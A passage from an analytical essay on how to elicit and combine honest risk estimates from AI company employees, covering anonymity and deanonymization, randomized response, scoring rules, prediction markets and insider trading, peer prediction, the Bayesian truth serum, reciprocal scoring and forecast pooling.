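None of these methods protects employees whose writing reveals who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can identify people from their posts. They summarized the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

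People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so a careful employee would be harder to find. But the team also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Among 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine and misidentified two. Today's agents are probably better at this.

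An employer would have an easier task than these agents did, because it only has to search its own staff and has years of their internal messages for comparison. Employees could ask a chatbot to rewrite their answers in neutral prose, which should disguise their style, but this wouldn't help much if an answer mentions a test that only 12 people saw.

A probability alone reveals far less than an explanation, which is another reason to collect it in a separate field. A sudden change can still be revealing, but the platform could hide exactly when it happened by publishing all changes in monthly batches.

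### Randomized response

Randomized response hides a person's true answer even from the analyst. Suppose a survey asks AI company staff whether they put the chance of a certain catastrophe above 10%. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever they believe. If π is the true share of people who would say yes, then

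share saying yes = ½π + ½ × ½

If 40% say yes, then 0.40 = 0.5π + 0.25, so the true share, π, is 30%. The analyst learns this without knowing whose answers were truthful.

A "yes" still reveals something about the person. People whose true answer is yes say so 75% of the time, and the others say yes 25% of the time. An employer who thought there was a 30% chance that an employee held this view would raise it to 56% after seeing a "yes". Repeating the survey weakens the protection, because after 12 monthly surveys with new coin tosses, people who hold the view would have said yes about nine times on average, and others about three times.

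The coin also makes the results much less precise. If y is the share who say yes and n is the number of respondents, the standard error of the estimate is

2 × √(y(1 − y)/n)

The table compares this with asking directly, assuming that the true share is 30% and everyone follows the instructions.

| Respondents | Standard error, direct question | Standard error, randomized response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 points | 24 points |
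| 132 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 5 points |

The first two rows match the sample sizes of Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 and its productivity survey that asked for names. With 16 people, an estimate of 30% would be nearly useless, since the true share could easily be 5% or 70%.

In larger surveys, randomized response can be worth the loss of precision if direct questions produce enough dishonest answers. Suppose 30% of staff hold a view but only 20% admit it when asked directly. A direct survey then underestimates the share by 10 points on average, however many people answer. If randomized response makes everyone answer honestly, its total error from bias and chance is smaller once there are more than about 80 respondents.

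In practice, randomized response makes only some people more honest. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues looked at studies in which researchers could check answers against the truth. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response, compared to 49% with other methods. The advantage was greater for more sensitive topics.

Evidence on a newer variant, the crosswise model, is harder to interpret. Respondents consider a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born between January and March, and report only whether their two answers are the same. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas found that across 141 items, the model's estimates were 4.88 percentage points higher than those from direct questions.

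Some of that difference may come from people who tick boxes at random, since random answers pull the estimate toward 50%. If the true share is 5% and a tenth of respondents tick at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%, a rise of 4.5 points without anyone being more honest. *Pouring water into wine* tested the crosswise model with a blood donation survey designed to separate honesty from random ticking, and reached a conclusion critical of the model. AI company staff might follow the instructions better than most people, but a platform would need to check this with a question whose true answer it already knows.

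### Track records and lasting pseudonyms

Stronger anonymity makes it harder for readers to judge an employee's accuracy. Nobody can score an individual's forecasts under randomized response, and readers can't assemble a track record from posts they can't link to the same person.

Anonymity also lets people choose which answers to take credit for. Peddinti and colleagues note that some Quora users who wanted a reputation answered anonymously and revealed themselves only if the answer became popular. A forecaster could likewise make many anonymous forecasts and claim only the successful ones. On Blind, users who forget their password must open a new account with their work email. They lose any good record they had built up, and a user with a bad record could presumably escape it by claiming to have forgotten the password.

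Proof of employment does not make anyone honest. A verified press officer could post reassuring estimates, and an employee with a grudge could invent a failed test. Both would have something to lose if they posted under their real names and readers found out.

The usual compromise is a lasting pseudonym, an invented name that a verified employee keeps for years. The site can score forecasts made under that name and suspend the account for lying, so the employee has a reputation to protect. Guo and Caine's figures are mildly encouraging, because pseudonymous users trolled much less than anonymous ones and, on Zhihu, only slightly more than people using real names. Quora has since replaced anonymous posting with pseudonymous profiles.

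A useful track record may take 200 forecasts, and every explanation posted along the way gives an investigator more clues to the forecaster's identity. Changing pseudonyms each year would discard the record and might not restore anonymity. When Lermen and colleagues matched accounts with one another or with LinkedIn profiles, their best method found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of its guesses were right. Leaving the company can also expose a forecaster. If a pseudonym loses its "current employee" label in a week when only three people leave, readers who know the three can probably guess whose it was. The site should therefore wait a random number of months before removing the label.

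A platform could give each employee one lasting pseudonym for probabilities and a new one for every explanation. Each explanation would appear with only a rough description of its author's record, such as "top quarter, over 150 forecasts". This would make it much harder to identify someone by combining details from many posts, while still telling readers whose numbers deserve attention. However, readers couldn't tell when several misleading explanations came from the same author, so the platform would have to keep track of authors who repeatedly mislead.

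## Payment for accuracy, with and without a known outcome

An employee who forecasts under a pseudonym can't easily turn a good record into a promotion or public respect. A platform could offer money instead, but how well that works depends largely on whether it pays for any answer, for an accurate answer, or for an answer that fits what other people say.

### Paying for an answer

Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let askers offer $2 to $200 for an answer, and the approved researcher who replied kept three-quarters of the payment. A dissatisfied asker could request a refund, but nobody checked years later whether the answer had been right. Higher prices made an answer more likely but, according to the reanalysis mentioned at the start, did not improve its quality.

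Paying people simply to answer could still be worthwhile on a risk platform. In the earlier example where unworried employees seldom spoke up, the published average was about 14%, while the true average was 7.4%. If a flat fee persuaded 80% of each group to answer, the published average would match the true one. But an employee would earn the same fee for a careless or dishonest estimate.

Jain, Chen and Parkes (2009) studied how the points on question-and-answer sites affect when people answer. In their model, each user holds one piece of information and decides when to post it, and the asker closes the question once the combined answer is good enough. If any one piece provides most of the value, giving all the points to the best answer makes everyone post immediately. If the pieces are worth much more together than apart, the same rule makes everyone wait, because the last person to post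 can build on the rest and win. Evidence about AI risk is often worth more in combination. For example, a failed safety test means more to someone who also knows that the company plans to release the model next week.

Arpita Ghosh and Patrick Hummel (2012) modeled sites that give one reward for the best answer and a smaller, equal reward for every other answer. If quality depends mainly on expertise, the site can set these rewards so that the right people contribute. They found that this still works when quality also depends on effort, but only if the ranking contains some error. In both models, the asker or the site can judge quality at least roughly, but voters on a risk platform may be unable to do so.

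### A payment that makes honesty optimal

For resolvable questions, a platform can wait for the outcome and pay according to accuracy, but some formulas reward dishonest reports. Suppose the platform charges an employee the distance between the stated probability r and the outcome, which is 1 − r if the event happens and r if it doesn't. An employee who believes the probability is 20% expects to be charged 0.2 × (1 − r) + 0.8 × r = 0.2 + 0.6r. This is lowest at r = 0, so the employee minimizes the expected charge by reporting that the event is impossible.

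Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes this temptation. If the employee believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Let p be the probability a person believes and r the probability they report. The slope of the expected penalty with respect to r is −2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(r − p). The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at r = p. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule because people expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

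Squared-error scoring penalizes small departures from honesty very little. If an employee believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting adds only (r − p)². Suppose the platform pays $1,000 times one minus the squared error. An employee who believes the risk is 20% expects $840 for reporting 20% and $825.60 for reporting 8%, a difference of $14.40.

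An employee can have far more than that at stake elsewhere. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing $1 million in unvested shares meant an expected loss of $50,000. The prize on that single question would have to be about $3.5 million for the payment to outweigh it. If a pseudonym cut the chance of dismissal to one in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to $100 and the prize needed to about $7,000, so protecting employees is much cheaper than offering prizes large enough to offset the risk.

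A smaller prize could still reduce shading. In the earlier formula, λ is the weight on the safe figure relative to accuracy. If money is the employee's only reason to be accurate, making the prize ten times as large cuts λ to a tenth of its value. An employee who believes the risk is 20% but reports 8% because λ is 2 would then report 17%.

Quadratic payments give especially weak incentives for accuracy about rare events. Someone who believes 3% and reports 1% loses an expected 40 cents on a $1,000 prize. The logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, penalizes this misreport more heavily. For a reported probability r, the score is ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. At $1,000 per point, the same misreport would cost an expected $13 or so. But a person who reports 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so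 a real platform would have to forbid answers of exactly 0% and 100%.

None of this helps with extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect the prize.

### How prediction markets work

A prediction market lets people choose how much to stake. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price can be read as a probability. In June 2026, government restrictions had cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Traders on Kalshi, a large American prediction market, put the chance that access would return before July 1 at 57%. Someone who believed the chance was 80% could buy at 57 cents and expect to gain 23 cents per contract. Such purchases push the price up toward the buyer's belief.

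In a small company there may be nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated trader for such cases, based on the logarithmic rule. Suppose the price is 8%, and an employee who believes the probability is 20% raises the price to 20%. With a typical setting, the employee gains about $916 if the event happens and loses about $140 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of $71 at that probability. In effect, the market pays people for improving on the previous estimate and pays nothing for agreeing with it.

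Prediction market prices are less reliable for events many years away, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so a contract with a 10% chance of paying that dollar would be worth about 6 cents instead of 10. A market can fix this by paying interest on the money traders put in.

### Markets inside Google, Ford and Koch

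Companies have used prediction markets to get honest forecasts from their staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) has the largest set of results, and analyzes markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. The published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls Koch "Firm X". Cowgill helped set up Google's markets while he worked there.

| Company | Who could trade | Main subjects | Reward |
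|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Quarterly company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Raffle with prizes of $10,000 a quarter |
| Ford | Staff in relevant departments | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates |
| Koch | 58 invited employees, 57 of whom took part | The economy, commodity prices and politics | Publicity for the best traders |

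The markets did well even though the rewards were small. At Ford, the market's squared error in forecasting sales was 25% lower than the company expert's, though chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Koch also beat the estimates that in-house experts had made when they set up the contracts.

Prices at Google and Koch were roughly calibrated, though events priced below 20% happened slightly more often than the prices implied. Ford's market on new car features did much worse. Features with mixed support among employees traded at fairly high prices but apparently never reached the required level of interest when Ford showed them to focus groups.

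Google's staff were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on good news, perhaps to impress management or because they believed in their own work. Optimism also rose with the company's share price. On a day when the stock gained 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. If AI company staff behave the same way, the team that built a model may be the wrong group to rely on for estimates of its danger, and those estimates may vary with the stock market.

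The optimism faded over time. Experienced and previously successful traders bet against it and made money, while unsuccessful ones tended to stop trading. Long-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but had less reason to defend any one project, were less optimistic and more profitable than others. A platform for AI company staff would need people like this, which is difficult if only a dozen employees know the results of a safety test. Confidentiality also kept Google from running markets on some projects, although its markets covered over 60% of its quarterly goals.

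Google's markets also show that employees will forecast bad news if a company lets them. For six quarters, Google failed to hire an executive for a new project, as traders had expected. A senior executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter. But the traders were only forecasting a delayed appointment, and executives had invited the forecasts.

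Traders who share an office may also add less information than the same number of independent traders. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another. Google has since started another internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021). Outsiders can learn from such a market only if the company publishes the prices, and a company would probably be least willing to publish them when they were alarming.

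### Trading on confidential knowledge

Public markets can publish without a company's permission, and some insiders already trade on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that the employee had used confidential company information on Polymarket and similar sites. It also describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that the markets have courted insiders, arguing that insiders' bets add information.

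The largest known case involves search data. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, betting on which people would top Google's list of the year's trending searches, and made about $1.2 million. Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* says he traded at least 23 contracts with near-perfect accuracy. These are allegations, and Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

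If the allegations are true, they show how markets draw out inside knowledge. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how the account first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then switched to the singer D4vd when Google's internal data changed. Confidentiality discourages this kind of updating on a site where people post estimates under their own names. The account was pseudonymous, but the FBI traced its cryptocurrency payments. A risk platform that paid pseudonymous employees would leave a similar trail.

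Rules on insider trading in prediction markets have tightened quickly. In March, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few of the more than 100 firms it had asked had explicit rules. By November, Apple had restricted its employees' use of prediction markets, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Polymarket rewrote its rules to bar people from trading when they might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome. The ban on influence matters for safety as well as fairness, because an employee who had bet on a security incident could profit by causing one.

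In February, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, issued an advisory. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains that a trade can be illegal if the trader uses confidential information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. In June, the agency also proposed a test for contracts that might be against the public interest, including those on war, terrorism and unlawful conduct (The Washington Times, 2026). A contract on a major AI-assisted cyberattack might well fall under that test.

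The drawback of these rules is that information nobody may trade on can't improve the price. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff between enforcement and the production of information. For most contracts, such as the one on which singer would top a list of searches, the public loses little if insiders stay out. A price that indicated an AI model was dangerous would be much more useful, but insiders would have the same duty of confidentiality.

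Cash prizes on a risk platform could conflict with employers' rules. OpenAI's policy forbids employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". A $1,000 payment for an accurate forecast based on internal test results would plausibly break it. Paying a charity of the employee's choice instead would remove most of the personal gain, but the forecast would still disclose confidential information. The simplest safe arrangement is for the company to agree in advance which questions staff may answer for money, though it would presumably exclude the most sensitive ones.

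### Scoring people against one another

Many of the most important questions have no outcome on which to base payment. Peer prediction methods instead reward a report by comparing it with other people's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005, mainly for ratings of products and sellers.

Suppose Dana and Eli have each seen separate evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Everyone agrees that 30% of such models are dangerous and that each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. If Dana's evidence points to danger, there is a 58% chance that Eli's does too. If hers points to safety, the chance that his points to danger is 26%. The platform asks Dana to report "dangerous" or "safe", converts her report into the matching probability, and scores that probability as a forecast of whether Eli reports "dangerous".

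If Eli is honest, Dana does better by being honest too, whether her evidence points to danger or safety. When it points to danger, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.35 for a report of "safe". The method rewards honesty because Dana's evidence helps her predict Eli's.

The method fails if Dana expects Eli to say "safe" whatever he has seen. Her best reply is then always "safe", which gives a squared error of 0.07, compared with an average of 0.21 if both are honest. They would therefore earn more by ignoring the evidence than by reporting it. Always answering "safe" is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by acting differently while the other carries on as before. Peer prediction also has an honest equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that people will settle on it. Staff at a company whose press office calls every model safe could easily settle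 on always answering "safe" instead.

The platform must also know the numbers in the example in advance. A site that has handled thousands of reviews of similar cameras can estimate how often reviewers agree, but nobody has comparable data on unreleased AI models.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, described in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), does not need such data. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted.

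Suppose a survey asks staff whether the chance of some AI catastrophe is over 10%. Every respondent predicts that 25% will choose "over 10%", but 40% do.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score for giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 25% | 40% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| 10% or less | 75% | 60% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |

The method adds a second score for the prediction, which gives people a reason to predict carefully. Someone who predicted the actual split of 40% and 60% loses no points, while someone who predicted 25% and 75% loses about 0.05 points.

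In theory, this makes people honest because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose employees who privately believe the risk is over 10% expect 35% of their colleagues to agree, while those who believe it is lower expect only 20% to think it is over 10%. A worried employee then expects about 35% to choose "over 10%", but expects the average prediction to be only about 25%, because it includes the lower predictions of the unworried. The worried employee's true answer should therefore be surprisingly common. Unworried employees can reason the same way about their own answer. So each person expects to score best by telling the truth, even if they know that most colleagues disagree.

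That makes the method attractive for AI company staff, since agreeing with the majority brings no automatic reward. But the method rewards people for reporting what they believe, and honest people can be badly calibrated, so a score of 0.47 doesn't mean the risk is over 10%.

Robin Hanson discusses a bolder use of the same idea in *Surprising Popularity*. If an answer is surprisingly common, better-informed people may have chosen it, so it can be treated as more likely to be true. Hanson sees this as a big advantage over prediction markets because the organizers never have to learn the truth. However, staff may also underestimate how worried their colleagues are because nobody discusses these worries at work. The alarming answer would then be surprisingly common whether or not it was right.

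### Where the truth serum can fail

Prelec's proof applies to very large groups whose members reason from the same starting assumptions. *Collective Revelation* explains that results of this type also treat people's beliefs as the outcomes of independent random events whose probabilities everyone knows. The beliefs of employees who have all read the same internal memo aren't independent, and comparing their answers can't reveal a mistake they all got from it.

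A minority can also change which answer scores higher by making false predictions. Suppose 100 employees take the survey above, and 20 of the 60 who chose "10% or less" falsely predict that 95% of staff will choose "over 10%". The method averages predictions by multiplying them and taking a root, so a few extreme ones have a large effect. The score for "over 10%" falls from 0.47 to 0.20, while the score for "10% or less" rises from −0.22 to 0.32. Their false predictions leave each of the 20 about half a point worse off, so they would need another reason to make them, such as loyalty to the company. Other employees who suspected the plan would have reason to give the reassuring answer, "10% or less".

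There are dishonest equilibria here as well. If every worried employee chose "10% or less", every unworried one chose "over 10%", and all of them predicted accordingly, everyone would get the same score as if they had been honest. Staff seem unlikely to do exactly this, but they could more realistically settle on a different unspoken meaning, for example that "over 10%" is the answer for people who want to make trouble. The scores would then reward people for reporting whether they want to make trouble.

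Few respondents would work any of this out, so the method depends on people believing that honest answers score higher. Some evidence suggests that people do believe this. In Weaver and Prelec's *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants marked which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize invented items, and participants whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims. The stakes were low, though, because nobody would lose their job for admitting that they didn't know a brand.

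### Scientists and questionable practices

A closer comparison is a survey that asked professionals to admit conduct that could embarrass them. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 replied anonymously. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and how many colleagues they thought had done so and would admit it. The researchers told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. The comparison group had no such incentive.

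| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving some experimental conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected result | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the result looked good | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive made the most difference for some of the more serious practices and little difference for those that many psychologists considered normal. This is encouraging for a risk platform, where the most sensitive answers are also the most valuable. But the figures for falsifying data come from a few dozen confessions at most, and nearly two-thirds of the psychologists didn't reply.

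Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz (2016) argued that some of the survey's questions were ambiguous, since there can be good reasons to leave a measure out of a paper. They also objected that the survey asked whether people had *ever* done something, which readers easily mistake for how often they do it. When they surveyed German psychologists with clearer wording and asked about frequency, they found much lower rates. Their criticism affects the overall level of admissions more than the difference between the two groups, because both groups answered the same questions.

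It is less certain that the difference came from the scoring formula. Respondents couldn't check how it worked, and a plain warning that dishonesty would cost a charity money might have had the same effect. The researchers also couldn't verify individual answers, so they inferred greater honesty from the higher number of admissions. That inference is reasonable for misconduct, which few people would falsely admit to, but it would be weaker for AI risk because some employees have reason to overstate the danger and others to understate it.

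### Reciprocal scoring

Another method asks people to predict the forecasts of a group known to be good at forecasting. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting strong forecasters into separate teams and paying each person for getting close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to match its median is to estimate the truth.

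Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with outcomes they could check. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group knew that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. For the third, the researchers drew five winners at random.

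On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for those who had no reason to be accurate. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51 (p = 0.03). Both groups spent a little over 40 minutes on the survey. Scoring people against a good panel therefore seems to be nearly as strong an incentive as scoring them on outcomes, at least for questions that resolve in a few weeks and that anyone can research online.

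Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions whose outcomes would never be known. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent, and tried to predict each other's estimates. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the same approach for forecasts of human extinction, where feedback comes too slowly or not at all.

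Forecasters who are paid for matching one another's answers could settle on a lazy one. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same figure. They could all do serious work and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without thinking. Nobody gains by departing from whichever figure the others choose. If everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the work, the others can win only by giving the careful answer too. For AI company staff, the equivalent would be at least one panel member whom everyone trusts to be frank.

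Inside knowledge is a more serious problem. Suppose an employee has seen a failed safety test and now believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other team, which knows nothing about the test, to settle on 5%. The employee earns the most by reporting 5%. Karger and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works when the evidence is an obscure article in a foreign language, but not when it is a confidential test result, which the other team has almost no chance of finding.

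Filling both panels with people who saw the test would solve this, but they would all work for the same company. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters lose α(f − θ)² for missing the truth θ and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average f̄, where f is the forecast and π is the size of the prize. This has the same form as the earlier shading formula, with the others' average in place of the safe figure. If a forecaster's coworkers shade their estimates down to 2%, the forecaster has an incentive to move toward 2% as well, and a larger prize strengthens that incentive. The method therefore encourages honest reports only if people expect their peers to report honestly.

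Reciprocal scoring is probably better suited to outsiders with strong forecasting records than to employees, because outsiders have no employer to please or secrets to keep. Employees could answer resolvable questions about new models and disclose whatever evidence they are allowed to. A panel of outsiders could then use those answers and that evidence to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

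## Combining many estimates into one

The fifth premise of the transfer argument is that ranking or combining the answers yields a calibrated figure. Even if every employee posted an honest number, readers would face dozens of different ones, and somebody would have to choose a summary. Forecasters call it pooling when a formula combines the estimates.

### Four ways to summarize three answers

Suppose three employees put the chance of some harm at 2%, 10% and 40%. A page ranked by votes shows the highest-voted answer first, so the top figure could be any of the three. The mean is 17.3%, and the median, or middle answer, is 10%.

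A less familiar option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If n people state probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

pooled odds = (p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^(1/n)

The three employees' odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.115, which converts to a probability of 10.3%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, this is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 33% to 50%.

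The median and the geometric mean nearly agree here, but only by luck. They separate once a single employee changes an answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34.0% | 10% | 21.5% |

Showing only the top answer suits a programming fix, which readers can test, but not a probability.

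The mean is the right choice if only one of the three employees understands the situation and nobody can tell which one. Each estimate then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall probability is 17.3%. The drawback is that the highest estimates largely determine the result.

The geometric mean of odds has a slightly better record than the median or the mean on ordinary forecasting questions. On 856 resolved questions from Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. But few of those questions concerned very rare events, where one tiny estimate can pull the geometric mean down, and an estimate of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other estimates.

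The median is the hardest of the three to manipulate, which matters on a platform where a press officer might enter 0.001%. It also hides disagreement. If one of three employees says 10%, the median is 10% whether the other two say 9% and 11% or 0% and 100%. A risk platform should probably publish both the median and the full spread of answers.

### Evidence that averages leave out

Pooling can give a badly calibrated estimate even when everyone is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 10% of models have a certain dangerous flaw, and a safety test is 2.25 times as likely to fail when the flaw is present. An employee who sees one failed test should raise the probability from 10% to 20%. If two employees have each seen a different, independent test fail, the failures together imply 36%. But both employees will report 20%, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds will all give 20% too.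 Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts that differ from one another always produces some miscalibration.

The usual remedy is extremizing, or moving the pooled figure further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two arguments for it. Random errors pull the mean toward 50%, because an estimate near zero can be wrong by much more upward than downward. Forecasters also stay closer to 50% because each knows their own information is incomplete, although the group as a whole has more. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt.

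Extremizing can go badly wrong for rare dangers. A common version squares the odds, which would turn the two employees' 20% into 5.9%, when the right answer is 36%. The failed tests were evidence of danger, so the correction should have moved the estimate up from 20%, further from the 10% starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) does measure the correction from such a starting point, but nobody knows the right one for an AI catastrophe.

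How far to push the average also depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both employees had seen the same failed test, 20% would be correct and need no adjustment. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, the average of close collaborators' forecasts needs little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that when forecasters share much of their information, moving the average toward the middle can be right.

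### Colleagues who share their mistakes

Pooling also relies on people's errors canceling out, which they do only if the errors differ. Suppose n people make errors of about the same size, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their mean is then only as reliable as the mean of this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 would count as about 1.9 independent respondents. Asking 160 would raise this to just under 2, and asking more could never raise it above 2, because the limit is 1/ρ.

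Nobody has measured ρ for AI company staff, but it is probably well above zero, since colleagues share evidence, an employer and often beliefs about AI.

Recruiting a few people from each of several companies therefore helps more than recruiting many from one. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a company and 0.1 between companies. Four people from each of four companies would count as about 4.3 independent people, while 160 people from one company would count as about 2.

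Adding outsiders helps for the same reason, if their errors differ from those of employees. Two outsiders whose errors were as small as an employee's, and unrelated to anyone else's, would add as much as the 160 colleagues. But outsiders know less about unreleased models, and one whose typical error is twice as large counts for a quarter as much, so the gain depends on the question.

A platform could average the estimates within each company first, and then across companies and outsiders, so that the company with the most enthusiastic staff does not dominate the figure. The method would still leave any mistake that the whole industry shares.

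### Letting forecasters see other answers

On a question-and-answer page, people usually read the existing answers before they write their own. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how this affects numerical estimates in a 2011 experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as crime figures over five rounds. When the students could see one another's estimates, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate.

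Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) had a more encouraging result with online groups of 40. People made an estimate, saw the average answer of their contacts, and revised. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the groups' averages tended to improve, because the people who were furthest off revised the most. When one person was connected to everybody, the group tended to move toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

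When people revise their estimates after seeing others', the average can become more or less accurate. Suppose the true figure is 10%, two people say 10% and a third says 40%, for an average of 20%. If only the third person moves, halfway toward the average, the new average is 16.7%. If instead the third person is famous and the other two move halfway toward 40%, the average rises to 30%.

A ranked page resembles the network with one person at the center, since most visitors read the top answer. It's also uncertain whether people with poor risk estimates would be the ones to revise them. Someone guessing the calories in a meal may sense that the guess is weak, while people on both sides of the AI debate can be very sure of their views. A platform can avoid most of these problems by hiding other answers until a user has entered a probability, then keeping both that first estimate and any revision.

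### Delphi and IDEA

Structured methods require this order. The oldest is Delphi, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer. Experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over two or three rounds.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. In October and November, they saw the group's comments and charts of its answers, and could revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

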